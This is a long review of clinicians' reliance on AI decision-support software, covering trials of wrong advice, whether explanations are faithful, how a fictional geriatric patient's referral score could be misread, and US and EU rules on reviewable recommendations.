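In a trial of clinicians reading brain scans, rejecting an AI's correct advice lowered accuracy more than following its mistakes did. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the trial, which appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Fifty radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians each looked for bleeding in 50 scans. They worked without AI, with its predictions alone, or with predictions and annotated images. The AI was right 80% of the time.

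This result is partly due to the program's advice being right 80% of the time. Participants had four chances to reject right advice for every chance to follow wrong advice, so rejecting even a modest share of the right advice would lead to many errors. With a less accurate program, the result could reverse even if the clinicians behaved the same way.

When the AI was right and annotated the scan, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as without AI. This figure combines the benefits of the prediction and the annotation. It also excludes cases where the AI was wrong, so it can't show whether annotations made wrong predictions more convincing.

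The Kenyan trial suggested that under-reliance may be common in routine care too. Clinicians answering a researcher's questions may pay more attention to advice than those with a full waiting room.

### Why do clinicians follow wrong advice?

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms. They lead to different predictions, but few experiments have tested them against one another.

A clinician may take an explanation as a sign of competence. If a program says "slow gait and polypharmacy suggest a high risk of falls", it sounds like a colleague who knows the subject, so she trusts the recommendation more. Khanna and colleagues estimated this extra trust by calculating how accurate each student must have assumed the AI to be. Suppose a student gives a medicine a 30% chance of being right, and the AI then recommends it. If the AI is right 73% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over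 the other four medicines, each of those gets 6.75%, and Bayes' rule gives a new probability of

0.3 × 0.73 ÷ (0.3 × 0.73 + 0.7 × 0.0675) = 0.82

A student who instead moves to 90% is treating the AI as if it were right 84% of the time. On average, students who saw reasons acted as if the AI were 88.2% accurate when it was right and 79.2% accurate when it was wrong. But the reasons raised this implied accuracy by only 4.3 points, so much of the excess trust probably had other causes.

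Some of the students' changes of mind may have been justified. One of GPT-4o's explanations pointed out that fenofibrate works particularly well for very high triglycerides, a type of blood fat. A student who didn't already know this had good reason to change her mind more than she would have after a recommendation alone. Khanna and colleagues compared recommendations with and without explanations but didn't compare good explanations with bad ones, so they couldn't separate learning from misplaced trust.

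The content of an explanation probably matters when clinicians make a treatment decision. If any explanation at all suggested competence, an empty one should work as well as a real one, but in the antidepressant experiment clinicians did no worse with wrong advice and a placebo explanation (0.311) than with wrong advice alone (0.298). In a 1978 psychology experiment by Langer and colleagues, people complied with a request more often when it came with a reason, even a nonsensical one, but this effect disappeared when complying had greater consequences.

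An explanation may also mislead by confirming a clinician's first impression. If a geriatrician already thinks that her patient needs a falls clinic, she may accept the explanation "because she fell before" without looking further. This mechanism should do the most harm when the clinician and the program make the same mistake. It fits a finding, described below, that doctors favour models whose explanations match their own reading of an X-ray. It fits less well with the results for the competent but unsure students, because many of them must have been leaning towards the right medicine before well-argued but wrong advice moved them away from it.

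Time pressure is a third possibility, since a clinician with two minutes left may accept a recommendation she would otherwise have questioned. But Spitzer and colleagues set no time limit, and their radiologists still followed many wrong diagnoses. None of the experiments in this section gave some clinicians less time than others, so we can't tell from them how much time pressure increases over-reliance.

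The last mechanism is the effort of checking a recommendation, which a clinician may decide, not always consciously, is or isn't worth the trouble. In that case, an explanation should reduce over-reliance only if it makes errors easier to find. A clinician can check "The patient has taken diazepam since March" against the record in seconds, but can check almost nothing in a list of five Shapley values without reconsidering the whole case.

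*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) supports the effort account. In one of its experiments, people relied less on wrong predictions when the explanation was more salient, and people who knew that the AI was wrong did not follow it. This part of the work was exploratory and its estimates are very imprecise, but under the sign-of-competence account, more salient explanations would have increased reliance on wrong predictions. The biased heatmaps also fit the effort account, because finding the error in them took several steps of reasoning.

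Training clinicians about AI doesn't seem to be enough to stop them from following wrong recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 physicians, all of whom had received AI training. Those who received only sound advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic accuracy, compared with 73.3% for those whose advice included errors.

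### Does a faithful explanation change reliance?

There is a good argument that faithful explanations should help clinicians catch wrong recommendations, because they can reveal a wrongly recorded fact, such as a mistimed walking test, that an unfaithful explanation might leave out.

*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) compared faithful and unfaithful explanations of the same programs in a study of 327 lay participants. Participants judged whether 15 tweets were offensive, first alone and then with the help of a program that was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. The program either highlighted four words in each tweet as its explanation or highlighted none. Faithful explanations highlighted the words that had determined the program's answer, while unfaithful ones highlighted words chosen at random. Papenmeier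 and colleagues counted it as trust when someone changed a correct answer to match the program's wrong one.

A program's accuracy affected trust more than its explanations did. Random highlights reduced trust in the program that was right 76% of the time, but faithful ones did not. Both kinds reduced trust in the most accurate program. Faithful explanations did not make people trust the program that was nearly always wrong. But people can easily see that a random word such as "the" doesn't make a tweet offensive. A plausible but unfaithful medical reason would be much harder to recognise, so this study may overstate how well readers detect unfaithful explanations.

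Other users have been less sensitive to bad explanations. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), faulty explanations didn't significantly reduce people's trust in a model's predictions, even when the predictions were inaccurate. The estimates were too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect.

In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) showed 22 doctors and 22 computer science students chest X-rays with pneumonia or a collapsed lung. Each X-ray came with highlighted areas and a very high or very low score for how faithful the highlighting was to the model. Participants then said whether they would recommend the model. The doctors' answers depended mainly on whether the highlights matched medical knowledge, even though the score directly indicated when an explanation was unfaithful. Students, who couldn't judge the X-rays, tended to go by the score.

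The same thing happened with butterflies. The researchers taught the students, but not the doctors, to tell male monarchs from females. The students then relied on what they knew, while the doctors tended to rely on the score. So the cause is probably knowledge of the subject, not anything specific to medicine. This is a problem for faithful explanations in geriatrics, because their readers will usually be experts.

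The models in this study were imaginary, and the researchers told participants that each image came from a different model with 97% accuracy. Doctors also judged whether to recommend a model, not whether to accept its advice about a patient. The study therefore doesn't answer the main question of whether clinicians would follow fewer wrong recommendations if a model's explanations were faithful rather than unfaithful. Papenmeier and colleagues compared faithful and unfaithful explanations directly, but only with laypeople.

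Jabbour and colleagues' results suggest that any benefit would depend on the form of the explanation. Their heatmaps showed clinicians that the model was using irrelevant features, and clinicians still followed it.

### Older patients with several conditions

Few of these results come from patients like those in geriatric care. The patients in the antidepressant experiment were aged 33 to 43, and those in the July 2026 study had no other conditions. Jabbour and colleagues' cases come closest because one of their models was biased about people over 80, but the published loss of 11.3 points is an average across all the biased models and patients.

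Wrong advice probably also lowers the accuracy of clinicians caring for older patients, because it has done so in several specialties and with several kinds of software. The size of the effect, and how much explanations contribute to it, could be quite different.

The record of an older patient with six diagnoses and ten medicines contains a reason for almost any recommendation. If a program wrongly suggests a falls clinic, it can probably cite a true fact about the patient that seems to support the referral. Clinicians may therefore find a wrong recommendation easier to confirm than in a short case with one relevant fact. But a geriatrician who knows the patient well has more information for rejecting bad advice than the participants in these experiments had.

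Care plans also contain several recommendations. If a program suggests five interventions and each has an independent 80% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A clinician who accepts or rejects the plan as a whole will usually be wrong about some of it. Checking all five separately takes five times the effort of checking one, so the effort per check would matter most for plans with several recommendations.

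Over-reliance is also harder to define when there isn't a single right answer. The experiments used exam questions, expert ratings or known diagnoses to determine which recommendations were wrong. Two geriatricians may reasonably disagree about whether a frail patient should go to a falls clinic, particularly if she doesn't want to. Researchers could count as wrong only the recommendations that nearly all experts reject, but they would miss the doubtful ones, where an explanation might have the most influence.

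Clinicians will probably also find it harder to learn from experience than the physicians in Vinas and colleagues' study, who still believed in meaningless labels even though they found out immediately whether each patient had recovered. A geriatrician may wait months to see whether a patient falls after a referral, and if the patient doesn't fall, the geriatrician can't know whether the referral was the reason.

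## How can a faithful explanation still be misread?

A faithful explanation is accurate about a program's calculation, but a clinician usually wants to know about the patient, and it is easy to mistake one for the other. An invented patient, Mrs Adler, is 84 and has heart failure, mild dementia and nine medicines. Her doctor's software suggests a referral to a heart-failure clinic and prints this calculation:

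| Input | Points |
|---|---|
| Nine medicines, at 0.03 each | +0.27 |
| Heart failure | +0.25 |
| Risk of hospital admission within a year above 30% (hers is 40%) | +0.20 |
| Dementia | −0.10 |
| Total | 0.62 |

The program suggests the clinic for any patient who scores at least 0.55. Its developer chose the points to match local clinicians' past referrals as closely as possible, counting a referral as 1 and no referral as 0. A score of 0.62 therefore means that clinicians referred roughly 62 of every 100 similar patients. The printout is complete except for the risk of admission, which a separate model estimates.

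### A reason is not a cause

The medicines added the most points, so Mrs Adler's doctor might conclude that they are causing her problems. If he stopped three of them, her score would fall to 0.53 and the program would no longer make its suggestion. But the number of medicines probably adds points because sicker patients take more of them, and some of the nine may be keeping her heart failure under control. Stopping those could put her in hospital. One of the others may well be harming her, but the 0.27 is not evidence of that.

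In *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the problem by simulating patients in whom diabetes caused kidney disease and also led doctors to prescribe insulin, which had no effect on the kidneys. They trained a model on 20,000 of these patients without including diabetes in the data. The model predicted kidney disease well, and insulin had the strongest association with its predictions. A doctor who stopped a patient's insulin to protect the kidneys would probably make the patient's health worse.

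The simulation also produced the opposite error. Smoking did cause kidney disease, by raising blood pressure, but it mattered least to the predictions because the model already had information about blood pressure. Carriero and colleagues used SHAP but point out that the same misreading is possible with a fully transparent model.

Researchers make this mistake too. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, published papers have used attributions to claim that one input is more important than another "for the underlying phenomenon", which no standard attribution method can show without strong extra assumptions.

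Changing one fact about a person tends to change others. In an example from *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, a bank advises a 32-year-old to add $10,000 to her account to get a loan. She needs two years to save it, and the model may treat her differently at 34. If Mrs Adler's doctor stopped her diuretic, fluid could build up within days and raise her risk of admission.

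### High risk and likely benefit

Mrs Adler's 40% risk of admission sounds like a good reason to send her to the clinic. How much she would benefit depends on how much of that risk the clinic can remove:

benefit = risk that the treatment can affect × share of that risk it removes

Suppose heart failure accounts for only 10 points of her 40% risk, and infections, falls and confusion account for the rest. If the clinic prevents a quarter of admissions for heart failure, it lowers her risk by 2.5 points. A 70-year-old man with heart failure, nine medicines and no dementia has a 25% risk, and heart failure accounts for 20 points of it. The clinic would lower his risk by 5 points, twice as much as hers, but he scores only 0.52, so the program doesn't suggest the clinic for him.

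*Absolute risk-based versus individualized benefit approaches for determining statin eligibility*, a modelling study of Chinese adults, compared choosing patients for statins by their risk with choosing them by their expected benefit. Among people aged 40 to 60, those who qualified only by benefit had an average LDL cholesterol of 4.0 mmol/L. Those who qualified only by risk had an average of 2.4 mmol/L, but their systolic blood pressure was about 20 mmHg higher. Statins lower cholesterol, so the second group would benefit less from them.

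Patients of different ages can also have similar risk but benefit differently from treatment. *MSGene*, a model of coronary artery disease, gives a 40-year-old with the highest genetic risk about the same ten-year risk (4.2%) as a 70-year-old with the lowest (3.9%). It estimates that statins would reduce the 40-year-old's lifetime risk by 5 percentage points and the 70-year-old's by 0.8.

Patients at high risk often benefit more from treatment, but it can also harm them more. In *Benefits and harms of antihypertensive treatment*, Wang, Koshiaris and colleagues (2026) used 5.6 million primary-care records to estimate the ten-year effects of blood-pressure drugs. Per 1,000 patients, the drugs prevented about eight major cardiovascular events and caused about two serious falls, though the estimate for falls ranges from four fewer to ten more. The episodes of low blood pressure they caused outnumbered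 the cardiovascular events they prevented. The gaps between benefits and harms were wider in older and frailer patients. This pattern partly follows from the researchers' method, which combined predicted risks with average treatment effects from earlier studies.

Some estimates of benefit are based purely on assumptions. *A multidomain early warning model for 12-month adverse outcomes in older adults* projects that an intervention would prevent one bad outcome for every 5 high-risk patients treated, compared with one for every 19 patients overall. The researchers assumed how effective the intervention would be, and they warn that the projection doesn't prove it works.

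Descriptions of software can encourage this misreading. *Developing a predictive model for high‐risk older adults and Age‐Friendly ED screening* (Hauser, 2025) describes an emergency-department score at Kaiser Permanente, an American health system. The score predicts deaths and use of services, but Hauser presents it as a way to identify older patients "who would benefit" from geriatric and cognitive assessments. These patients may well benefit, but accurate predictions of death aren't evidence that they will.

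### What past referrals can show

Mrs Adler's doctor might take "clinicians referred 62 of every 100 similar patients" as evidence that the clinic helped those patients. But the developer used no data on what happened to them afterwards, so the program would give her the same score even if the clinic had helped nobody.

Polygrid can be misread in the same way. A patient whose polygon matches the average outline for a referral resembles the people who received that referral, whether or not it helped them.

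A program trained on past decisions learns the habits behind them. In Mrs Adler's program, dementia has −0.10 points because local clinicians referred people with dementia about 10 percentage points less often than otherwise similar patients. Perhaps many of these patients didn't want to go, which would be a good reason. Perhaps the clinic turned away anyone who couldn't attend alone, or doctors assumed that people with dementia couldn't manage the treatment. The printout would be the same in all three cases. De Lima and colleagues also cite some evidence that referral rates depend on how well professionals tolerate ambiguity and uncertainty.

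The program can turn a modest difference in past care into a large one. Suppose two women have Mrs Adler's heart failure and risk of admission but take only six medicines, and one of them has dementia. The woman without dementia scores 0.63 and the woman with dementia 0.53. Clinicians referred about 63% of patients like the first and 53% of those like the second. The program suggests the clinic for all patients like the first and for none like the second. If clinicians follow its advice and the developer later retrains it on their referrals, dementia will probably lower patients' scores even more.

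Unequal access to services has the same effect. If the clinic is hard to reach from nearby villages, doctors there may refer fewer patients, and a program that uses the patient's address will learn to suggest the clinic less often for villagers. Removing the address may not solve this, because a correlated input can take its place.

Training a program on patients' outcomes instead of clinicians' decisions doesn't remove the influence of past care. The best-known example is an American project from the mid-1990s, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The project aimed to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat low-risk patients at home. One program learned the rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death.

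Asthma actually makes pneumonia more dangerous. But hospitals usually sent patients with both conditions straight to intensive care, which was so effective that these patients died less often than the others. In slides for a 2017 talk, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. These invented numbers show how treatment can reverse the pattern:

| Deaths per 100 patients | With asthma | Without asthma |
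|---|---|---|
| If everyone received ordinary care | 20 | 11 |
| With the care they actually received | 8 | 11 |

The data contain only the second row. A model trained on these data predicts deaths accurately as long as patients with asthma go to intensive care. If a hospital used the model to decide whom to send home, it would withhold from them the treatment that had made the prediction accurate. The explanation "asthma lowers this patient's predicted risk" would still be completely faithful to the model.

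Mrs Adler's 40% could have a similar flaw. If nurses visited most past patients with dementia every day, those patients may have had fewer admissions, and the estimate would be too low for her without such visits.

Even the outcome a model predicts may depend on past practice. The model in Hanson, Crain and colleagues' *Development and validation of an electronic health record 3‐year risk model* (2025) predicts which primary-care patients aged 65 or over will receive a dementia diagnosis within three years. Hanson and colleagues note that more than half of people with cognitive impairment have no diagnosis. A low score may therefore mean that a patient is unlikely to develop dementia, or that doctors tend to overlook it in people like her.

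### Facts the program never had

Mrs Adler's printout doesn't mention her kidneys, her breathlessness or whether she wants to go to the clinic. Her doctor might assume that the program included these facts and they made little difference to its recommendation, when it has no data on them.

A fact can also be missing for just one patient. If nobody had diagnosed Mrs Adler's dementia, her score would be 0.72 and the printout wouldn't mention the condition. The doctor should read this as "no dementia on record", not as "no dementia".

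A missing measurement can affect the score. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients had a heart rate recorded as zero, meaning that nobody had measured it or staff had assumed it was normal. Most results for blood urea nitrogen, a test that can reveal kidney damage, were recorded as zero for the same reasons. Caruana and colleagues' model predicted a lower risk for patients without a result, probably because doctors tend not to order the test for people who look healthy. A patient whose doctor forgot to order it would also get the lower risk.

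### Why older patients are harder

Mrs Adler may care more about staying at home than living longer. *Cardiovascular Risk Prediction in Older Adults*, a review, notes that quality of life may matter more than prevention when life expectancy is short, and that risk models can't assess a patient's values. *Risk prediction tools in multiple long-term conditions management* (Arakelyan, Anand and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 30 professionals and focus groups with 28 patients and carers in Scotland. A geriatrician said that "some patients should never come to hospital", and some of the patients and carers worried that hearing about risks would cause needless anxiety.

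Limited life expectancy also affects how many years a risk prediction should cover. Most cardiovascular models designed for older adults predict risk over five years, while most guidelines set treatment thresholds for ten-year risk. The review cites a New Zealand study in which the average ten-year risk was 2.5 times the five-year risk. A patient with a five-year risk of 8% might therefore have a ten-year risk of about 20%. A doctor who compared the 8% with a ten-year threshold of 10% would wrongly conclude that the patient was below it.

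Older patients' conditions also interact. Mrs Adler's dementia may make it hard for her to take nine medicines correctly, and a drug for her heart could lower her blood pressure and make her fall. The program adds points for each condition separately, so its explanation can't show these interactions. The geriatrician in Arakelyan and colleagues' study trusted prediction tools more for less complex patients, because frail patients can deteriorate quickly and unpredictably.

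The measurements are often uncertain. One GP in the study ran the electronic frailty index, which software calculates from patients' records, and it classified 40 patients as severely frail. After applying two other frailty measures, the GP thought that only about eight probably were. The GP thought the index gave too much weight to age and the number of conditions, and missed conditions that were under control. This is one doctor's account of one practice, so it isn't an error rate. Assessments by professionals have problems too. Szabo, Bills and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Internal Validation of an Electronic Medical Record–Based Machine Learning Model*, list subjectivity among the limitations of existing frailty tools, including the Clinical Frailty Scale. If Mrs Adler's 40% depends on a frailty rating that another assessor would have put lower, the printout doesn't show this.

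The oldest and frailest people are also often missing from the data. Wang and colleagues note that existing cardiovascular risk models were not designed for people aged 85 or over or those who already have cardiovascular disease. Mrs Adler is 84 and already has heart failure, but a program could still apply such a model to her and print a faithful explanation of the result. In the American Geriatrics Society's position statement, *Generative AI in the care of older adults*, Bharija, Khan and Pavon (2026) warn that language models' training data may under-represent discussions of goals of care, deprescribing, and assessments of function and cognition. They want developers to validate these systems in older people, using outcomes that matter at their age.

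### Who could notice the fault?

Faithful explanations also help people find such faults. The 1990s researchers discovered the asthma problem because one of their methods produced readable rules. They inferred that their more accurate neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected that, but they didn't know what else the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women might also have received especially intensive treatment and so appeared to be at low risk. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression, in which they could see and change the weight for asthma.

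Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate readable model on data from the same project. It also predicted lower risk for patients with asthma, and it did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that these last two groups, too, received earlier or more aggressive care.

But people noticed the asthma rule because it contradicted medical knowledge. The −0.10 for dementia does not, and a doctor who shares the habit behind it will probably find it sensible.

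A surprising pattern can also be accurate. In Carriero and colleagues' simulation, older age raised the risk of kidney disease in the general population but lowered the model's predicted risk. The model had learned only from hospital patients, among whom younger people had kidney disease more often. The pattern was accurate for those patients, so a developer who changed it would make the predictions worse. *cc-Shapley* (2026) similarly argues that without knowing what causes what, people can't reliably tell from feature attributions whether a model is correct.

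Even an obvious fault can be hard to correct. Caruana and colleagues suggest removing the asthma term or using expert knowledge to make it positive. But nobody can estimate the term's correct size from the data, because hospitals seldom gave patients with asthma ordinary care. Removing the dementia term from Mrs Adler's program would stop it from copying unfair refusals, but the program would also suggest the clinic more often to patients who don't want to go.

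Mrs Adler's doctor can notice faults that depend on facts about her, because he may know that she stopped three of the nine medicines last month or that she has refused to go back to hospital. He could also notice an implausible term such as the one for asthma, but only if he has a patient with asthma and the software shows him the inputs that lowered the score. If it showed only the two largest reasons, he wouldn't learn that dementia had counted against Mrs Adler.

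He can't tell from one printout whether past patients benefited from the clinic or whether villagers had fewer referrals. A developer can compare groups of patients, find out what happened to them, and study past decisions directly. *ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) describes how researchers train a model to predict who received a treatment, then use SHAP to check whether the main predictors are plausible clinical reasons. According to *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026), developers still use explanations mainly to inspect finished models, and rarely to stop a model from learning a misleading pattern.

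The developer will still need clinicians' help. A programmer may see nothing odd in a rule that asthma lowers risk, and only someone who has worked in the area may remember that the heart-failure clinic used to turn away people with dementia.

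## What should a clinician see before acting on a recommendation?

Mrs Adler's printout doesn't show her doctor whether the clinic is likely to help her, or how often the program is right about patients like her. A fuller screen could show both, and each would help prevent a different mistake.

| Information | Mistake it could prevent | Example for Mrs Adler |
|---|---|---|
| The program's reasons | Acting on a wrong entry in the record | The nine medicines include three she has stopped |
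| Evidence about the treatment | Confusing high risk with likely benefit | The clinic can prevent only some of her admissions |
| Uncertainty | Treating a borderline score as a firm answer | Her 0.62 is not far above the threshold of 0.55 |
| Performance on similar patients | Trusting a good average where the program is weak | It may do badly for people over 80 with dementia |
| Alternatives | Considering only the suggested option | A nurse could visit her at home |
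| Missing data | Assuming the program considered everything | It has no data on her kidneys |

Only the first row requires an explanation of the calculation. A developer can measure a black-box model's performance, or list the facts it lacks, without knowing how it works.

In *Explainability and Human Oversight for AI-Generated Exercise Guidance in Digital Healthcare*, Pan, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose a similar list for software that gives exercise advice: evidence sources, risk warnings, the reasoning and reasonable alternatives. They based the proposal on a literature review and haven't tested it. Showing alternatives could backfire, since listing them increased over-reliance among the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment.

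### Accuracy on similar patients

In *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), Wang and four co-authors argue that software should report how well it did on past cases similar to the current one. They say that the most common approach in practice is to state a system's overall accuracy, but that doing so did not improve decisions in a study of 272 people. The study appears to have been first reported in Behzad, Gurney and colleagues' *Beyond Predictions* (2025), which has the same number of participants and the same five-group design. All four of its authors also worked on the later article.

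The participants were American adults from an online recruitment site, not clinicians. They looked at facts such as a person's age, education and working hours, and judged whether that person earned more than $80,000 a year. After ten practice cases, each participant made 40 judgements for a bonus and found out after every one whether it was right. Four of the five groups also saw suggestions from a program that was right for 32 of the 40 people.

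| What participants saw | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| No program | 78.0% |
| The program's suggestion | 79.0% |
| Suggestion and overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% |
| Suggestion and the program's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Suggestion, overall accuracy and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without the program, and they gained fewer than two correct answers out of 40. The program's own confidence worked about as well as its accuracy for similar people.

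To calculate the accuracy for similar people, Behzad and colleagues trained a decision tree to predict where the program would be wrong. The tree sorted people into groups, and the screen showed how often the program had been right about the person's group, for example 82.5% of the time. The tree was only 66% accurate at telling the program's right answers from its wrong ones.

The researchers chose cases so that these figures would sometimes mislead. The confidence and the accuracy for similar people were both low, as they should have been, for four of the program's eight mistakes, but both were high for the other four. The next table shows how each figure changed the odds that participants followed the program, compared with seeing only its suggestion.

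| Extra information | Program right | Program wrong, figure low | Program wrong, figure high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 2.1 times | 0.6 times | 2.8 times |
| Accuracy for similar people | 2.2 times | 0.6 times | 1.9 times |

The confidence score and the program's accuracy on similar cases both helped when they were informative and did harm when they weren't. According to *Beyond Confidence Scores*, accuracy on similar cases was "especially valuable" when the program was wrong but confident. The original results don't support this, because seeing that figure nearly doubled the odds of following this wrong advice. It may have done less harm than the confidence score, but the difference was not statistically significant.

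A clinic would also have to decide what counts as a correct recommendation. In the income study, predictions could be checked against whether each person earned more than $80,000. For a referral, the developer might count agreement with past clinicians, agreement with geriatricians who review the case, or a better outcome for the patient, and these measures could give very different accuracy figures.

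Mrs Adler's score already shows how often clinicians referred similar patients, so grouping patients by score again would add nothing unless practice had changed. Grouping them by age and diagnosis could reveal a weakness that the score does not show.

An accuracy figure based on a small group of similar patients is unreliable. If the program was right about 16 of 20 such patients, its accuracy is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. If it was right about 160 of 200, the interval runs from about 74% to 85%. The screen should show the number of patients as well as the percentage. The developer should also define the groups before seeing the results, because someone who can choose among many definitions of "similar" can usually find one that makes the program look accurate.

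Another approach is to show the past cases themselves. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024) points out that clinicians can't verify a prediction from saliency maps or Shapley values. The paper's method instead retrieves images with the diagnosis the program predicted, so the clinician can compare them with the patient's X-ray. Comparing three patients' records would take a geriatrician much longer than comparing three X-rays, so the method may not work well for referrals.

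### Asking for the clinician's decision first

Software could also hold back its recommendation until the clinician has recorded her own plan. She would then have to think about the patient before reading a persuasive reason, and any disagreement with her plan would be obvious.

There is weak evidence that deciding before seeing a recommendation helps. All the students in Khanna and colleagues' experiment answered each question before they saw any advice, and written reasons still made wrong advice more harmful, so deciding first doesn't fully protect people. It might still have helped, but the experiment couldn't test that because no group saw the advice immediately.

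In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024) tried a different way of making physicians engage, by asking some of them to judge whether the software's list included the correct diagnosis. These physicians were no more accurate than the others, though the study was small.

Deciding before seeing the recommendation could increase under-reliance, because a clinician who has committed to a plan may defend it against good advice. In *Calibrating Reliance*, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini treat misuse and disuse of second-opinion systems as problems that designers have to address together.

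We don't know from these studies how clinicians would react to the extra step in a full clinic. If recording a plan takes 20 seconds and a clinician receives 30 recommendations a day, that takes ten minutes a day. Asking for a plan only when the score is close to the threshold, or when a mistake would be serious, might reduce this to two or three minutes. But the software would then have to identify the difficult cases, and it would miss those where it was wrong with high confidence.

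### Time and workload

An emergency-department trial shows how quickly doctors can stop using software, even when its advice is good. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the trial, which appeared in *Nature Medicine*. It covered 1,138 patients over four weeks in two parallel units, one of which had SHAKED, a decision-support system built on several language models. Reviewers considered 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate.

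Doctors' use of the system fell from 68% to 30% over the study. With each additional hour on shift, the odds that a doctor would open it fell by 28%. For example, a doctor with a 60% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have a 29% chance after four hours and a 10% chance after eight.

Tiredness, which Yesil blames for the decline, can't fully explain it, because tiredness can build up during a shift but use also fell over the four weeks. Perhaps the novelty wore off, or doctors found the system wasn't worth the trouble. The odds of their using it were about three times as high for radiology consultations. The average stay was 4.9 hours in both units, so the system didn't noticeably speed up care.

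The trial didn't compare explanations or focus on older patients. Still, a geriatric clinic should expect some doctors to skip a long screen, particularly late in the day. Designers should test the screen at that time too, not only with volunteers who have set aside an hour.

### The US rule on independent review

In the United States, a 2016 law called the 21st Century Cures Act exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains its interpretation of the law in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance dated 29 January. To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

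- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as heart tracings.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's diagnoses or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decisions without replacing her judgement.
- It enables her to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

FDA treats software that fails a criterion as a device, though failing doesn't make the software illegal. Software that advises patients or caregivers can't meet all the criteria, which rules out most of the 40 systems for older people that de Lima and colleagues reviewed.

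For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends a plain-language description of the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. It also recommends telling the professional which inputs the software needs, how its logic applies to this patient, and whether any data are missing or unexpected. To avoid information overload, the FDA suggests putting the most relevant information first and making more detail available. These recommendations aren't binding, and a developer can meet the criterion in another way.

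Software for time-critical decisions doesn't meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that FDA did not make clear which decisions count as time-critical.

Mrs Adler's program could be hard to classify. FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that predicts future cardiovascular events from facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure, unless the prediction covers only the next 24 hours. Its examples of devices also include a program that predicts hospital admissions for heart failure from data such as daily heart rate and blood pressure. Mrs Adler's program uses her risk of admission over a year to suggest a routine referral, so it is probably closer to the first example,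 but its developer would still be wise to ask FDA.

The guidance never requires an explanation to be faithful, but one example comes close to doing so. In it, software suggests follow-up after a mammogram, and its developer says it learned from 100,000 cases. The software fails the fourth criterion partly because the professional can't find out which "key variables" influenced its recommendations. A list of variables that didn't influence them would presumably fail too. But FDA doesn't specify how to test whether the listed variables influenced a recommendation, and SHAP and LIME can give different lists for the same patient. FDA mentions usability testing, which could show that professionals understand an explanation without showing that it is true.

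In another of FDA's examples, a program that ranks depression treatments fails because it doesn't provide the full studies behind its ranking or identify those that best match the patient. So a faithful explanation of how the program calculated its ranking may not be enough if the clinician can't examine the evidence it used.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the providers and users of "high-risk" systems. These can include software that is a medical device and needs an outside body to assess it, as referral software often will. Three articles bear on explanations:

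| Article | What it requires | When it applies to high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| 13, transparency | The organisation using the system can interpret its output and use it appropriately | 2 August 2028 for medical devices |
| 14, human oversight | The people overseeing it can interpret its output correctly, watch for over-reliance and override it | 2 August 2028 for medical devices |
| 86, explanation | A person whom a decision seriously affects can obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | In practice, probably 2 December 2027 |

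The amended Article 113 sets the dates for Articles 13 and 14. The date is earlier, 2 December 2027, for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include emergency triage and decisions by public bodies about who is eligible for healthcare services. Article 86 is outside the chapter that the EU postponed, but it covers only systems that Annex III makes high-risk, and that classification doesn't apply until December 2027. Annex III doesn't list ordinary referral advice, so Mrs Adler probably couldn't use Article 86 to demand an explanation.

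The requirements for medical software could still change before 2028, because the European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lets the European Commission limit some of them where medical-device law already gives equivalent protection. Providers and organisations that use AI must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of it. These measures may be worthwhile, but physicians trained in AI still followed wrong advice in a trial.

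None of the three articles mentions faithfulness or gives a way to test for it. A supplier that gave doctors false reasons would probably struggle to show that the doctors could "correctly interpret" the output, as Article 14 requires. But a supplier could also provide accurate general documentation and no explanations for individual patients. A hospital in the US or the EU that wants faithful explanations should therefore ask for them in its contract, along with the results of tests such as deleting inputs.

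### A screen for Mrs Adler

The following screen would suit a routine appointment. The figures about the clinic and the program's past performance are invented.

| Text on the screen | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| Nine medicines (list last checked in March), heart failure, mild dementia. Is this correct? | The doctor can correct the record before the program uses it |
| Consider the heart-failure clinic. Score 0.62, threshold 0.55. | He can see how close the score is to the threshold |
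| Medicines +0.27, heart failure +0.25, admission risk above 30% +0.20, dementia −0.10 | This is the whole calculation, including what counted against her |
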